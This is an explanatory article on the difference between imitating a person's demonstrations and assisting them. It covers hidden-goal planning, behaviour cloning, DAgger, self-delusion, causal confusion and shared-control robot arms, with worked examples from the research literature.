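# Learning from Demonstration versus Assistance: Why a Helper May Need to Model a Person's Policy Rather Than Imitate It

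## What is the difference between imitating a person and assisting one?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a machine learns a skill by watching a person perform it. In assistance, the machine watches to work out what the person is trying to achieve, then acts so that they achieve it more easily. Both start from a record of what someone did, and both usually involve a statistical model of that person's behaviour. An imitating machine does what the model predicts the person would do, while an assisting machine uses those predictions to choose its own actions, which may look nothing like the person's. A machine can therefore be good at imitating a person but poor at helping them, or helpful without being able to do the person's job itself.

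### A grid of rooms

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built a small computer game on a grid of 49 rooms, some of them blocked. A person starts in the centre room and must fetch something, such as wood, food or gold. Each room has four doors. The person can go through a door only after someone opens it, and it shuts after one time-step, so at most one door is open at a time. The person takes turns with a helper (also called an assistant or robot in the literature). The helper can only open doors. It cannot push the person through them or fetch the item itself.

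The *state* is a description of the present situation that is complete enough to plan from. Here it records which room the person is in and which door, if any, is open, so there are 49 × 5 = 245 states. An *action* is a single move. The person has nine actions: opening any of four doors, stepping in any of four directions, and picking up what is in the room. The helper has five actions, which are opening any of the four doors and a *no-op*, which does nothing. Each list is an *action set*, and the two need not match.

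The *goal* is the object the person wants to reach. *Cost* is what the person incurs on the way, which in this game is one unit for each door they open themselves. Doors the helper opens add no cost. *Reward* is the negative of cost, so opening a door earns the person a reward of −1. Both are counted from the person's side, and the helper has no separate score.

The central term in this subject is the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for a given goal. Papers write it π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. The rule has to use probabilities because people are not consistent. Someone who wants gold might leave the centre room by the north door eight times in ten and by the east door otherwise. In the model of Fern and colleagues, the person's policy can be arbitrarily bad, because its purpose is to describe what the person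 does.

### Three uses of the same record

Suppose a machine has watched someone play this game fifty times and has recorded every state, every action and the object picked up at the end. The gold lies due east of the centre, but when this person wants it, they habitually go round by the north, through two more doors than necessary.

A machine can imitate a person by learning from recorded stretches of play, called *demonstrations*, to produce the actions the person would produce. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, a form of supervised learning that treats the record as a set of worked examples and trains an ordinary prediction program to predict the person's action from the state. This method does not model why the person acted as they did. The goal, if it is included at all, is just another input. If the resulting policy controls a robot that can walk, and somebody sends the robot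 for gold, it goes round by the north, as the person would.

The machine can also infer what the person wants and then do the job in the person's place. The usual tool for inferring what someone wants is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects a lot of it, whereas the inverse problem starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal and identified its central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks two rooms east might want the gold there, the food in the room beyond, or the exercise.

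The ambiguity may do little harm if a machine only has to perform the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might include speed and distance from other cars. Their algorithm stops after a small number of rounds and produces a policy that does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Learning a reward helps when circumstances change. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's argument that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the grid, a walking robot that had concluded that the goal was gold and the northern route was only habit would plan its own route and go straight east.

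The machine can instead *assist* the person, which means choosing actions to lower the person's expected cost of reaching a goal the helper cannot see. Suppose the helper that opens doors sees the person in the centre room and thinks gold is the most likely goal. The east door is on the shortest route, but this person is about to take a detour north. A helper with a decent model of the person opens the north door, then the next one along the detour, and saves the person a unit of cost each time. Some of the people who played the game for Fern and colleagues did behave like this, keeping to a fixed path whatever the helper did.

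So the learned policy is the output of imitation and an input to assistance. Once a behaviour-cloning program has learned the person's policy, the machine uses it to choose its own actions. A helper instead plans with its estimate of that policy, its *policy model*. It uses the model backwards, to infer which goals would make the person's actions likely, and forwards, to predict what the person will do next given a supposed goal. The forward use is clearest when the helper considers a no-op, or doing nothing, because it then has to evaluate the person's next move, which only the policy model can predict. The planning produces a policy for opening doors, which is different from the person's policy that the helper modelled.

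*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a learner that has acquired another agent's mapping from states to actions may imitate it or "deliberate with it in its own decision-making process". A machine that takes over the whole task falls somewhere between these two uses. To infer the person's goal, it needs an assumption about how their actions depend on that goal, but once it has the goal, it can leave the person out of its plans.

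A machine that has inferred a person's goal can either adopt it as its own or help the person achieve it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns from their behaviour that they want coffee. If the robot adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, which is no use to anyone. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and observation changes only the robot's estimate of what that reward is. Adopting the person's reward would be a hard mistake to notice in an apprentice driver, because the apprentice is supposed to value the same things on the road as the expert. With coffee, the mistake determines whether the robot brings the cup to the person or keeps it.

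Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let the person teach the robot on purpose, in a two-player model called an assistance game. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with habits and a goal, who acts without considering the helper's reasoning.

### Planning around a hidden goal

The standard mathematical framework for planning when outcomes are uncertain is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a cost for every step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The planner always knows which state it is in. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

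In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the planner can't see the whole state and gets only observations that bear on the hidden part. A card player, for example, sees their own hand but not the others, and treats every bet as a clue. The planner keeps a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each thing the hidden part might be. It revises this belief after every observation and uses it to choose actions. An action can be worth taking because it makes progress or because it brings information, and weighing one against the other is a large part of why these problems are hard to solve.

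In the door game, only the person's goal is hidden from the helper, which sees the room, the doors and everything the person does. The helper might begin with a probability of one third each on wood, food and gold. Then the person steps north. If this person often goes north for gold and hardly ever for food, the probability of gold rises and that of food falls, and after another step or two the helper can be fairly sure of the goal. The helper's choice has to depend on the whole history of the round, because two people in the same room may have taken routes that point to different goals. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, introduced the name hidden-goal Markov decision process (hidden-goal decision process for short) for this special case, in which only the goal is hidden.

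The model assumes that the goal stays the same throughout a round, but real people's goals can change. In a 2006 workshop version of their study, Fern and colleagues explain that they told subjects what to fetch instead of letting them choose, because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds halfway.

### From apprentices to assistants

Work on imitation came first. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985), in *LEAP*, defined *learning apprentice systems* as programs that people consult in the course of their normal work, and that acquire new knowledge by observing and analysing the steps their users take. The expert programs of the time needed a lot of knowledge, and getting it into them was the bottleneck. LEAP's users were engineers designing integrated circuits, and the program could learn from problems they would be solving anyway. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, in *A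 Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, reviewed the 31 machine-learning papers at a leading artificial intelligence conference that year and listed learning apprentices among the areas receiving the most attention. Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994), in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, reported on CAP, an apprentice for managing a meeting calendar, which a secretary at their workplace had been using since June 1991.

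Researchers in *programming by demonstration* had the related aim of letting people automate their own tasks without learning to program. In the introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993), a collection of work on the subject, Allen Cypher wrote that a user's knowledge of how to perform a task on a computer should be enough to create a program that performs it. The first such system, David Smith's Pygmalion, dates from 1975.

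The crudest form of imitation is the macro recorder, which stores keystrokes and mouse clicks and plays them back. Cypher gives examples of how this literal copying can fail. A user records copying this month's sales figures from cells A1 to A15, but then a new employee joins the department and the replay misses row 16. Another user records dragging an advertisement onto a backup disk, but the icons have since moved, so the replay drops a document of phone numbers into a price-list folder.

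The designers therefore had to deal with intent. In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a chapter of the same book, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby distinguish systems that made the user spell out what a recorded step stood for, such as Pygmalion, from systems that guessed. Cypher's program, Eager, detected repetition and highlighted objects on the screen to show how it had interpreted the pattern. This was still some way from assistance, because the guess about intent was used to produce a better copy, a program that could continue the task once the user stopped.

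In his foreword, Alan Kay looked further ahead, to interfaces that would recognise most of a person's goals and complete them automatically. He left open whether anyone could build one without requiring the user to state the goal. Cypher, a pioneer of programming by demonstration, now writes on his personal website that a different technology, large language models, has made his dream of end-user programming come true.

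Prasad Tadepalli co-wrote a paper on apprentices with Mahadevan, Mitchell and others in 1993. In the following decade he worked on assistance instead, with Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan and Kshitij Judah. In their 2007 paper, Fern and colleagues gave the helper the objective of minimising overall cost and measured success by how much it reduced the user's effort. Their 2014 paper contrasts this approach with the earlier work, which judged a system by how quickly it learned to imitate its user. Fern and colleagues observe that people expect their secretaries to learn about them, but not usually to replace them. A secretary studies the boss's habits "not so much to imitate her, but to help in the most effective way".

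Under the new measure, the experiments tested how much a helper reduced the person's cost. Twelve computer science graduate students played the door game, and the researchers compared each student's cost with the lowest cost possible without a helper. Under one method of choosing doors, the total cost fell from 750 to 339, an average saving of 55%. Under another, it fell from 882 to 435, an average saving of 51%. A helper that opened doors at random would have saved about 25%. One that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%, with most of the remaining cost coming from the first door, which the person always opened. These figures don't measure resemblance to the person, so a helper that predicted every step but opened no doors would have scored zero.

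The unassisted costs are calculated for optimal play, because the team recorded people only when they were playing with help. Real players on their own could not have done better and would probably have done worse, so the comparison if anything understates the benefit. Assistance still saved roughly half the cost when players took roundabout routes, and players said in a survey afterwards that they liked how the system tolerated these routes.

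## When is copying a person enough, and when does it fail?

According to Fern and colleagues, a helper may as well take over the whole job if it can take exactly the same actions as the person and its time and effort don't matter compared with the person's. The helper in the door game doesn't meet these conditions because it cannot walk. A robot would meet them if it could walk, open doors and pick things up, and its time and effort didn't matter. It would still have to work out which object the person wanted before fetching it.

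Copying is an attractive way to build such a robot because nobody has to write down the goal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that a task such as grasping an object is often simple to demonstrate but hard to design a reward for. A robot that copies also doesn't need to explore by trial and error, so it tends to learn from less data and train more stably. Imitation has worked for driving, helicopter flight and video games. Language models are also pre-trained by imitation, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats predicting the next word as a special case of behaviour cloning.

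Copying may well be enough if the person does the task well, the copier has the same information as the person, and the recordings cover the situations the copier will meet. When one of these conditions fails, copying can go badly wrong, even if the copier can take all the same actions as the person.

### Small errors on a long task

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a program will face the same mix of cases in use as in training. A program that copies a person breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

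Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations that the person's own runs pass through, the copier picks a wrong action with probability ε. Those runs may contain no example of recovering from a mistake, so assume the worst: after its first mistake the copier is lost, and every step from then on costs 1. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it wastes T − t + 1 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the argument in this form. Since (1 − ε)^(t−1) is never more than 1, the expected waste is at most

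ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows as T². A longer task offers more chances to make the first mistake, and each mistake has more steps left to ruin. With an error rate of 1%, a ten-step task wastes about 0.5 steps on average and a twenty-step task about 2, nearly four times as many. A hundred-step task wastes about 37. If the same program answered a hundred unrelated questions at the same error rate, it would get one wrong.

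More recordings of good behaviour may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, and the program kept falling off. Extra laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were all much alike and none of them showed how to get back from the edge.

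Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning on the person's runs. Then the learner takes control, and the algorithm records the situations the learner gets into, including the bad ones. The person labels each one with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled situations to the training data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. After a few rounds, the data include the kinds of trouble the learner gets into.

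How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can find a policy whose cost exceeds the person's by roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. A kart that has drifted towards the edge can be corrected quickly, so u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in some such tasks no algorithm can avoid this problem, even if it can ask a perfectly consistent person what to do as it learns.

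In the kart game, DAgger collected one lap per round. After five rounds its policy almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. This expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the plain copier had no examples of being pressed against one and sometimes got stuck there. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it learned to get out after the expert labelled those positions.

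DAgger is still a standard fix, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). Its drawback is that it needs a person to answer questions about situations they did not choose, some of which are dangerous when the task is driving a car. Labelling can also be slow and expensive, and most practical imitation still relies on recordings alone.

### What later analyses changed

Foster and colleagues showed that learning from recordings alone can work better than the T² argument suggests. They analysed behaviour cloning with *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the program at each step by log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the action the person took. Language models are already trained this way. Minimising the total penalty selects the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most probable.

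The proof works with whole runs as well. Until the copier and the person first disagree, their runs are identical, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A run that contains a disagreement can lose at most R, the largest total reward on offer. The copier's expected shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance of any disagreement, and that chance falls as demonstrations accumulate. If the person always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

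8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using programs as the experts, and found that longer tasks did not need more demonstrations once they had put the rewards on a common scale.

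Ross and Bagnell's result still holds. A fixed error rate of ε per step can still lead to a total loss of T²ε. Foster and colleagues showed that a given number of demonstrations can limit the errors over a whole run better than the older calculation assumed. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no method of questioning the person improves on this guarantee in general.

The result above depends on three assumptions. The first is that the copier uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, the T² can return, and DAgger can help again. The second is that the candidate policies include the person's. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* studies the case where they do not, and finds that error amplification is avoidable in principle, but that there is a limit to how far any efficient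 algorithm can reduce it. The third is that the person is consistent. When the person's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T² in the worst case, although it grows more slowly if those choices vary little in their consequences.

Copying is also harder when actions are continuous, as when a robot steers or grips. A copier can press the same button the person pressed, but it cannot match a steering angle exactly, so it will make some error on every run. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the copier's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for *stable* systems, in which disturbances die away on their own, and even when the demonstrator behaves smoothly and predictably.

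Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and the copier can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Any smooth, deterministic policy that matches the demonstrations well enough will destabilise one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe on both, since both are stable, but it would not be imitation. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy they tried.

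The result applies to any method that learns a policy of this simple kind from the recordings alone. That includes inverse reinforcement learning without further contact with the environment, so inferring the person's reward does not avoid the problem by itself. More complicated policies can avoid it. With *action chunking*, the robot commits to several actions at a time, so it has fewer chances to react to its own errors. A diffusion policy generates actions by a random process that can vary sharply from one situation to the next. Both did better than plain cloning in the simulation. Even plain behaviour cloning can keep the errors small if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

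### The demonstrator's ceiling

Even if errors never compound and the copier matches the person perfectly, it performs only as well as the person. Training scores a copier on resemblance, so nothing pushes it towards better actions. If the person habitually takes the northern detour to the gold, more recordings will only make the robot reproduce that detour more exactly. DAgger has the same limit, because its labels come from the same person. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues is also relative to the person's performance, however poor that is.

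A copier can do better than the person it copies when the person's mistakes are random slips. Suppose a person chooses the best door 80% of the time in each of ten rooms and otherwise picks another door by accident. A copier that reproduces these probabilities picks the best door in all ten rooms about 11% of the time, as the person does, while a copier that always takes the person's most common action picks the best door every time.

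In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this effect in chess. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. The method relies on *low-temperature sampling*, which makes the model's most likely moves even more likely. This helps when players make different mistakes, because their errors are spread over many moves while most of them choose the good one.

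Averaging over a person's actions removes errors only when they are scattered, not when the person keeps making the same one. If the gold is due east but the person leaves by the north door eight times in ten, a low-temperature copier, which picks the most common action, would go north every time. It would do worse than the person, who goes east the other two times.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can surpass its sources. In *skill denoising*, it removes their random errors. In *skill selection*, it relies on different experts for different questions, and in *skill generalization*, it combines what they know to answer questions that none of them could. The last two depend on a varied set of experts. A machine that copies one person can smooth out that person's random errors, but to correct a habitual mistake it needs some measure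 of success besides resemblance to that person, such as the rewards a learner collects by trial and error.

### Two buttons

The copier may also lack something the person knows. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two buttons is correct for a round of ten presses. A light shows green after a correct press and red after a wrong one. The person has been told which button is correct and presses it every time. A machine learns from recordings of many such rounds, but it isn't told which button is correct in a new round.

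Half the recorded rounds begin with the left button and half with the right, so a machine that copies the person picks its first button at random, with equal probability. In every recording, the person keeps pressing the button they started with, so the copier does the same. In half of all rounds, this makes all ten of its presses wrong. A learner that treats the first press as a test and switches if the light goes red is wrong at most once per round. On average, the copier makes five wrong presses per round, compared with 0.5 for the learner that tests.

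The recordings give the copier no reason to switch, because the person never sees a red light. "Repeat the last press" and "switch after red" both fit every recording. A few recorded mistakes would not fix the problem, because the copier treats its own presses as though the person had made them. Suppose the person presses the correct button 99% of the time and the light is accurate 90% of the time. The copier presses left and sees red. The light favours the right-hand button by 9 to 1. But a left press by the person would favour the left-hand button by 99 to 1, and the copier gives its own press the same weight. Together these give odds of 99/9, or 11 to 1, in favour of left. The copier will very probably press left again, and if it sees red again, the odds rise to 121 to 1, so repeating the mistake makes it more certain.

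*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion*. In its minimal example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. If an expert who knows where the prize is opens box 1, an onlooker should conclude that the prize is in box 1. But a machine's choice carries no information about the prize if the machine opened box 1 only because it had to open something. A copier that applies the onlooker's reasoning to its own choice becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picks.

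The correct calculation treats the machine's own action as an *intervention*, a term from the study of causation for setting something from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the machine observes afterwards. The faulty update and the correct one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

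where ∝ means "is proportional to" and do(a) marks an intervention. The faulty version has the extra factor P(a | θ), the probability that the person would take this action if θ were true. That factor belongs in the calculation when the person acted, since they acted on their knowledge of θ. It has no place there when the machine acted without that knowledge. In the noisy button game, dropping it leaves odds of 9 to 1 for the right-hand button after a single red light.

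Ortega and colleagues compared the two updates on a game with five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chose the best one 60% of the time. They show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. With the faulty update, one run pulled the same wrong lever nineteen times, another settled mostly on a different wrong lever, and the third happened to find the best one. With the correct update, all three runs tried several levers and ended up mainly pulling the best one.

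Even a large set of recordings does not remove the fault. Suppose the person pressed right in a recording, but the machine presses left while training on it. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with a left press can't supply the missing information, because it probably comes from a round in which left was correct. Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings are not enough in general, unless the designer adds assumptions about what the hidden fact might be. The problem is much milder when observations reveal the hidden fact almost immediately, or when someone can tell the machine what it is.

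### Causal confusion

A copier can go wrong in a similar way even when it has all the information it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the copier learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the car doesn't brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A second copier that can't see the dashboard learns to brake when there is a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

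The pedestrian is a cause of the person's braking and the light is an effect of it. Both predict braking equally well as long as the person drives, so tests on more recordings don't expose the error. De Haan and colleagues present driving results from earlier work that used a realistic video game. A policy with access to the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. But when it controlled the car, it drove only about half as far as the other policy, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

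Their remedy is to train a single network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find which subset contains the real causes. One way to find it is to ask the expert about the situations on which the candidate policies disagree most. On a simple control task and a simulated hopping robot, this took far fewer questions than DAgger. The other way is to run the candidates and compare their total rewards. This worked better on the Atari games, where questions to the expert were ineffective, but it requires someone to supply a reward, which copying normally avoids.

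The misleading input is often the copier's own previous action. People mostly go on doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a copier can predict them well by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and tries to fix it during training, using only recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related case in which a driving policy has learned that a stopped car stays stopped. According to that paper, each variety of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another variety. The paper describes asking the expert as a general remedy, but an expensive one.

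### When interaction cures the fault

In the two-button game, DAgger would let the machine press a button and then ask the person what they would press next. If the machine has pressed left and the correct button is on the right, the person answers "right". The training data now include a red light followed by a switch, which never appeared in the original recordings, so the machine can learn to use the light. The procedure is the same as in the kart game, but Ortega and colleagues note that the reason for it is different. A copier that could predict the person's actions exactly would hardly need DAgger to correct compounding error. When the person has hidden knowledge, however, the bias remains no matter how good the model is or how many recordings it has.

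Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, show that a learner trained through interaction, on the results of its own actions, can match the expert's average performance in the long run if it remembers what has happened, its observations eventually reveal the hidden fact, and its early mistakes are recoverable. The learner can either question the expert or practise in the environment and compare its behaviour with the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues are sceptical of offline fixes for copycat behaviour because they find that a general guarantee requires interaction.

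In tests on a five-button version of the game, the copier trained on recordings often chose a button at random and was still pressing it after 2,000 steps, so in those settings it was right one time in five. The interactive learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Oddly, the copier did better when the expert made more mistakes, because each press then counted as weaker evidence. In the two-button game, if the person is right only 80% of the time, a press is evidence of 4 to 1 for that button, and a single red light, at 9 to 1 against it, outweighs the press.

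The same pattern appeared in simulated running robots whose experts knew a target speed that the learners had to discover. A memory of the last five steps made the plain copier perform worse. It did not hurt the learner trained with DAgger, which eventually predicted the expert better with the memory than without it. Swamy and colleagues assume that the hidden fact stays fixed throughout a round, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden facts that change during a round.

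Interaction can't help if the light is right only half the time, since no amount of pressing would identify the button. If a single wrong press ends the round, the feedback comes too late to use. Even a successful learner makes mistakes at the start that the person would not have made.

The fact hidden from a robot that fetches things is usually what the person wants that day. If a copying robot guesses and steps north, it has learned nothing about whether the person wants gold, even though its recordings may link that step with gold. If a helper waits and sees the person step north, it can correctly use the same policy model to infer the goal, because the person knew the goal when taking that step.

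## What if the helper and the person can do different things?

The person's policy, π(a | s, g), gives probabilities only for the person's actions, so a helper can copy it only where it has an equivalent action. In the door game, both players can open doors, so a helper could do some good by opening whichever door the person was about to open. But it would have nothing to copy on the turns when the person steps through a door. Fern and colleagues also built a kitchen game in which the helper could do nearly everything the cook could, except pour ingredients into the bowl, which nobody can undo, or put them back on the shelf. In other jobs, the helper and the person have no actions in common.

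A helper can aim to lower the person's cost even if the two have no actions in common. It estimates the person's total remaining cost after each of its own possible actions, including doing nothing, and picks the action with the lowest estimate.

### Three folders on a screen

Fern and colleagues tried this on the task of finding the right folder when opening or saving a file. The person clicks through a hierarchy of 226 folders. The helper suggests three folders in the file window, which opens in the first of them. The person needs no clicks if the first folder is the right one, and one click if the second or third is. Otherwise the person navigates through the hierarchy as usual. Only the helper makes these suggestions, and it has about 5.6 million possible choices at each turn, since it matters which folder comes first but not how the other two are ordered.

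A helper that can predict where the person is going must still work out what to display. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of ten subfolders of the same project folder. If the helper puts three of the subfolders on the screen, the person needs no clicks one time in ten, one click two times in ten, and two clicks (up to the project folder and down again) the other seven times. The average is 1.6 clicks. If the window opens in the project folder instead, every subfolder is one click away. The project folder is therefore the better first suggestion, even though the person never wants to save anything there.

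Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had built the original folder predictor for a research project called Task Tracer. Their program used supervised learning and took the number of clicks into account, but it made only one prediction per request. It also considered only folders the person had used before and the folders above them. Fern and colleagues changed both things. Their helper revised its three suggestions after every click, because someone who ignores all three and clicks elsewhere has given evidence about where they are going. It also considered every folder in the hierarchy, using the mixture

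P(f) = μ × P₀(f) + (1 − μ) × P₁(f),

where P₀ is the original program's probability for folder f, P₁ spreads probability evenly over all the folders, and μ is the share of past requests that went to a folder the person had already used. Early in a task people open many new folders, so μ is low. It rises towards 1 as they settle into a few.

The test replayed 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. A simulated person took a suggestion whenever it shortened the path and otherwise followed the best route. The average number of clicks per request was:

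| | One prediction | Revised after each click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previously used folders only | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The Windows default needed about 2.6 clicks, so most of the saving came from the original program. The two changes together saved a further 0.14 clicks per request, or about 112 clicks over the data set. That is more than their separate savings combined, probably because a helper restricted to old folders can never offer a new folder, even if it revises its list after every click.

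The real requests were paired with simulated clicks. A real person might overlook a good suggestion, and the helper would then take the next click as evidence that the person didn't want it. I expect the benefit of revising to be somewhat smaller in practice.

Fern and colleagues call it awkward, if not impossible, to treat this problem as supervised learning or programming by demonstration. The original program shows that supervised learning can solve much of the problem, provided that the program learns where the person is going and uses a count of clicks to choose what to display, in which case it is no longer imitating anyone.

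### A robot that can only stack slowly

A robot can have the same job as a person but be unable to take the same actions. Paul Christiano gives an example in the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can't work that fast, but it can stack the blocks in ten seconds or knock them over in nearly the same way as the person does.

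A common way to score a copy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each thing the robot might do, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the robot is to do it than the person, then average over the robot's behaviour. If the robot stacks slowly with probability q and otherwise fails, its divergence from the person is

q × ln(q / 0) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / 0.05).

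The person never stacks slowly, so the first term is infinite for any q above zero. If the robot always fails, that term drops out and the divergence is ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. Minimizing the divergence therefore produces a robot that always fails, even though the person it copies nearly always succeeds.

Other measures don't help much. The logarithmic loss used in behaviour cloning corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction, of the person from the robot. It is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks in three seconds. The chance that the person and the robot do the same thing on a given trial is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails. Christiano adds that failing makes the robot hardest to tell from the person, though this is not quite true of every test. A judge who sees one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can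 identify its source 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly up to 95% of the time. Even under this test, the robot has no reason to stack the blocks.

It is much easier to rank the options by how much the person would lose. A slow stack takes seven extra seconds and a collapse undoes the whole job, so the robot should stack slowly unless those seconds matter more than the blocks.

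To keep copying possible, Christiano suggests making the formats match by recording a person who operates the robot by remote control. If the person is bad at that, one program can handle the basic motions while the person decides what to do with them, and a second program can learn to copy the pair. In the block example, the recordings could then include slow but successful stacks, because the assisted person would be using motions the robot can make. Where exact copying is still impossible, Christiano falls back on having the robot maximise either the outcome, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or a human rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible but would like an alternative, because maximisation has its own problems.

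### Sharing control of a robot arm

Some disabled people already use this kind of machine help when they operate a robot arm with a joystick. An arm that can put its hand anywhere at any angle has six *degrees of freedom*, or independent ways to move: three for position and three for orientation. The joystick controls two at a time, and the person presses a button to switch to another pair. Eating is among the tasks these users most want help with, but most of them don't try it with the arm because it takes too much effort.

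In *shared control*, a helper moves the arm along with the person. The person cannot move in all six dimensions at once, because the joystick doesn't allow it, but the helper can. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat the job as a planning problem with a hidden goal. At each step the person pushes the joystick, the helper revises its probabilities for the possible goals, and it then chooses a motion. Let Q_g(x, u, a) be the estimated cost of reaching goal g when the arm is in position x, the person's input is u and the helper's action is a. If b(g) is the current probability of that goal, the helper looks for the action that minimises

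Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a),

where the sum runs over all the goals. If three objects stand on the far side of a table, moving forward lowers the cost for all of them, so the helper can start before it knows which one the person wants.

The formula is an approximation, called *hindsight optimisation*, which assumes that the goal will become known at the next step. A helper that plans this way never moves just to learn more about the goal. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because the person's continued steering provides information anyway, and because people would probably find it frustrating if the arm moved just to test them.

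The helper infers the goal only from the joystick input. If it also counted the arm's movement, which it partly causes, it would keep raising the probability of whichever goal it already rated likely. The copier in the two-button game made the same mistake when it treated its own presses as the person's.

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each tried this new method and a standard *predict-then-act* method, which adds more help as its confidence in a single goal grows. With the new method, people were faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they did not like it better. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (prefer the new method), although with ten people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. One participant got faster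 with practice but wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Those who liked the new method tended to let the arm do most of the moving and correct it slightly, while those who preferred the old one often resisted the help.

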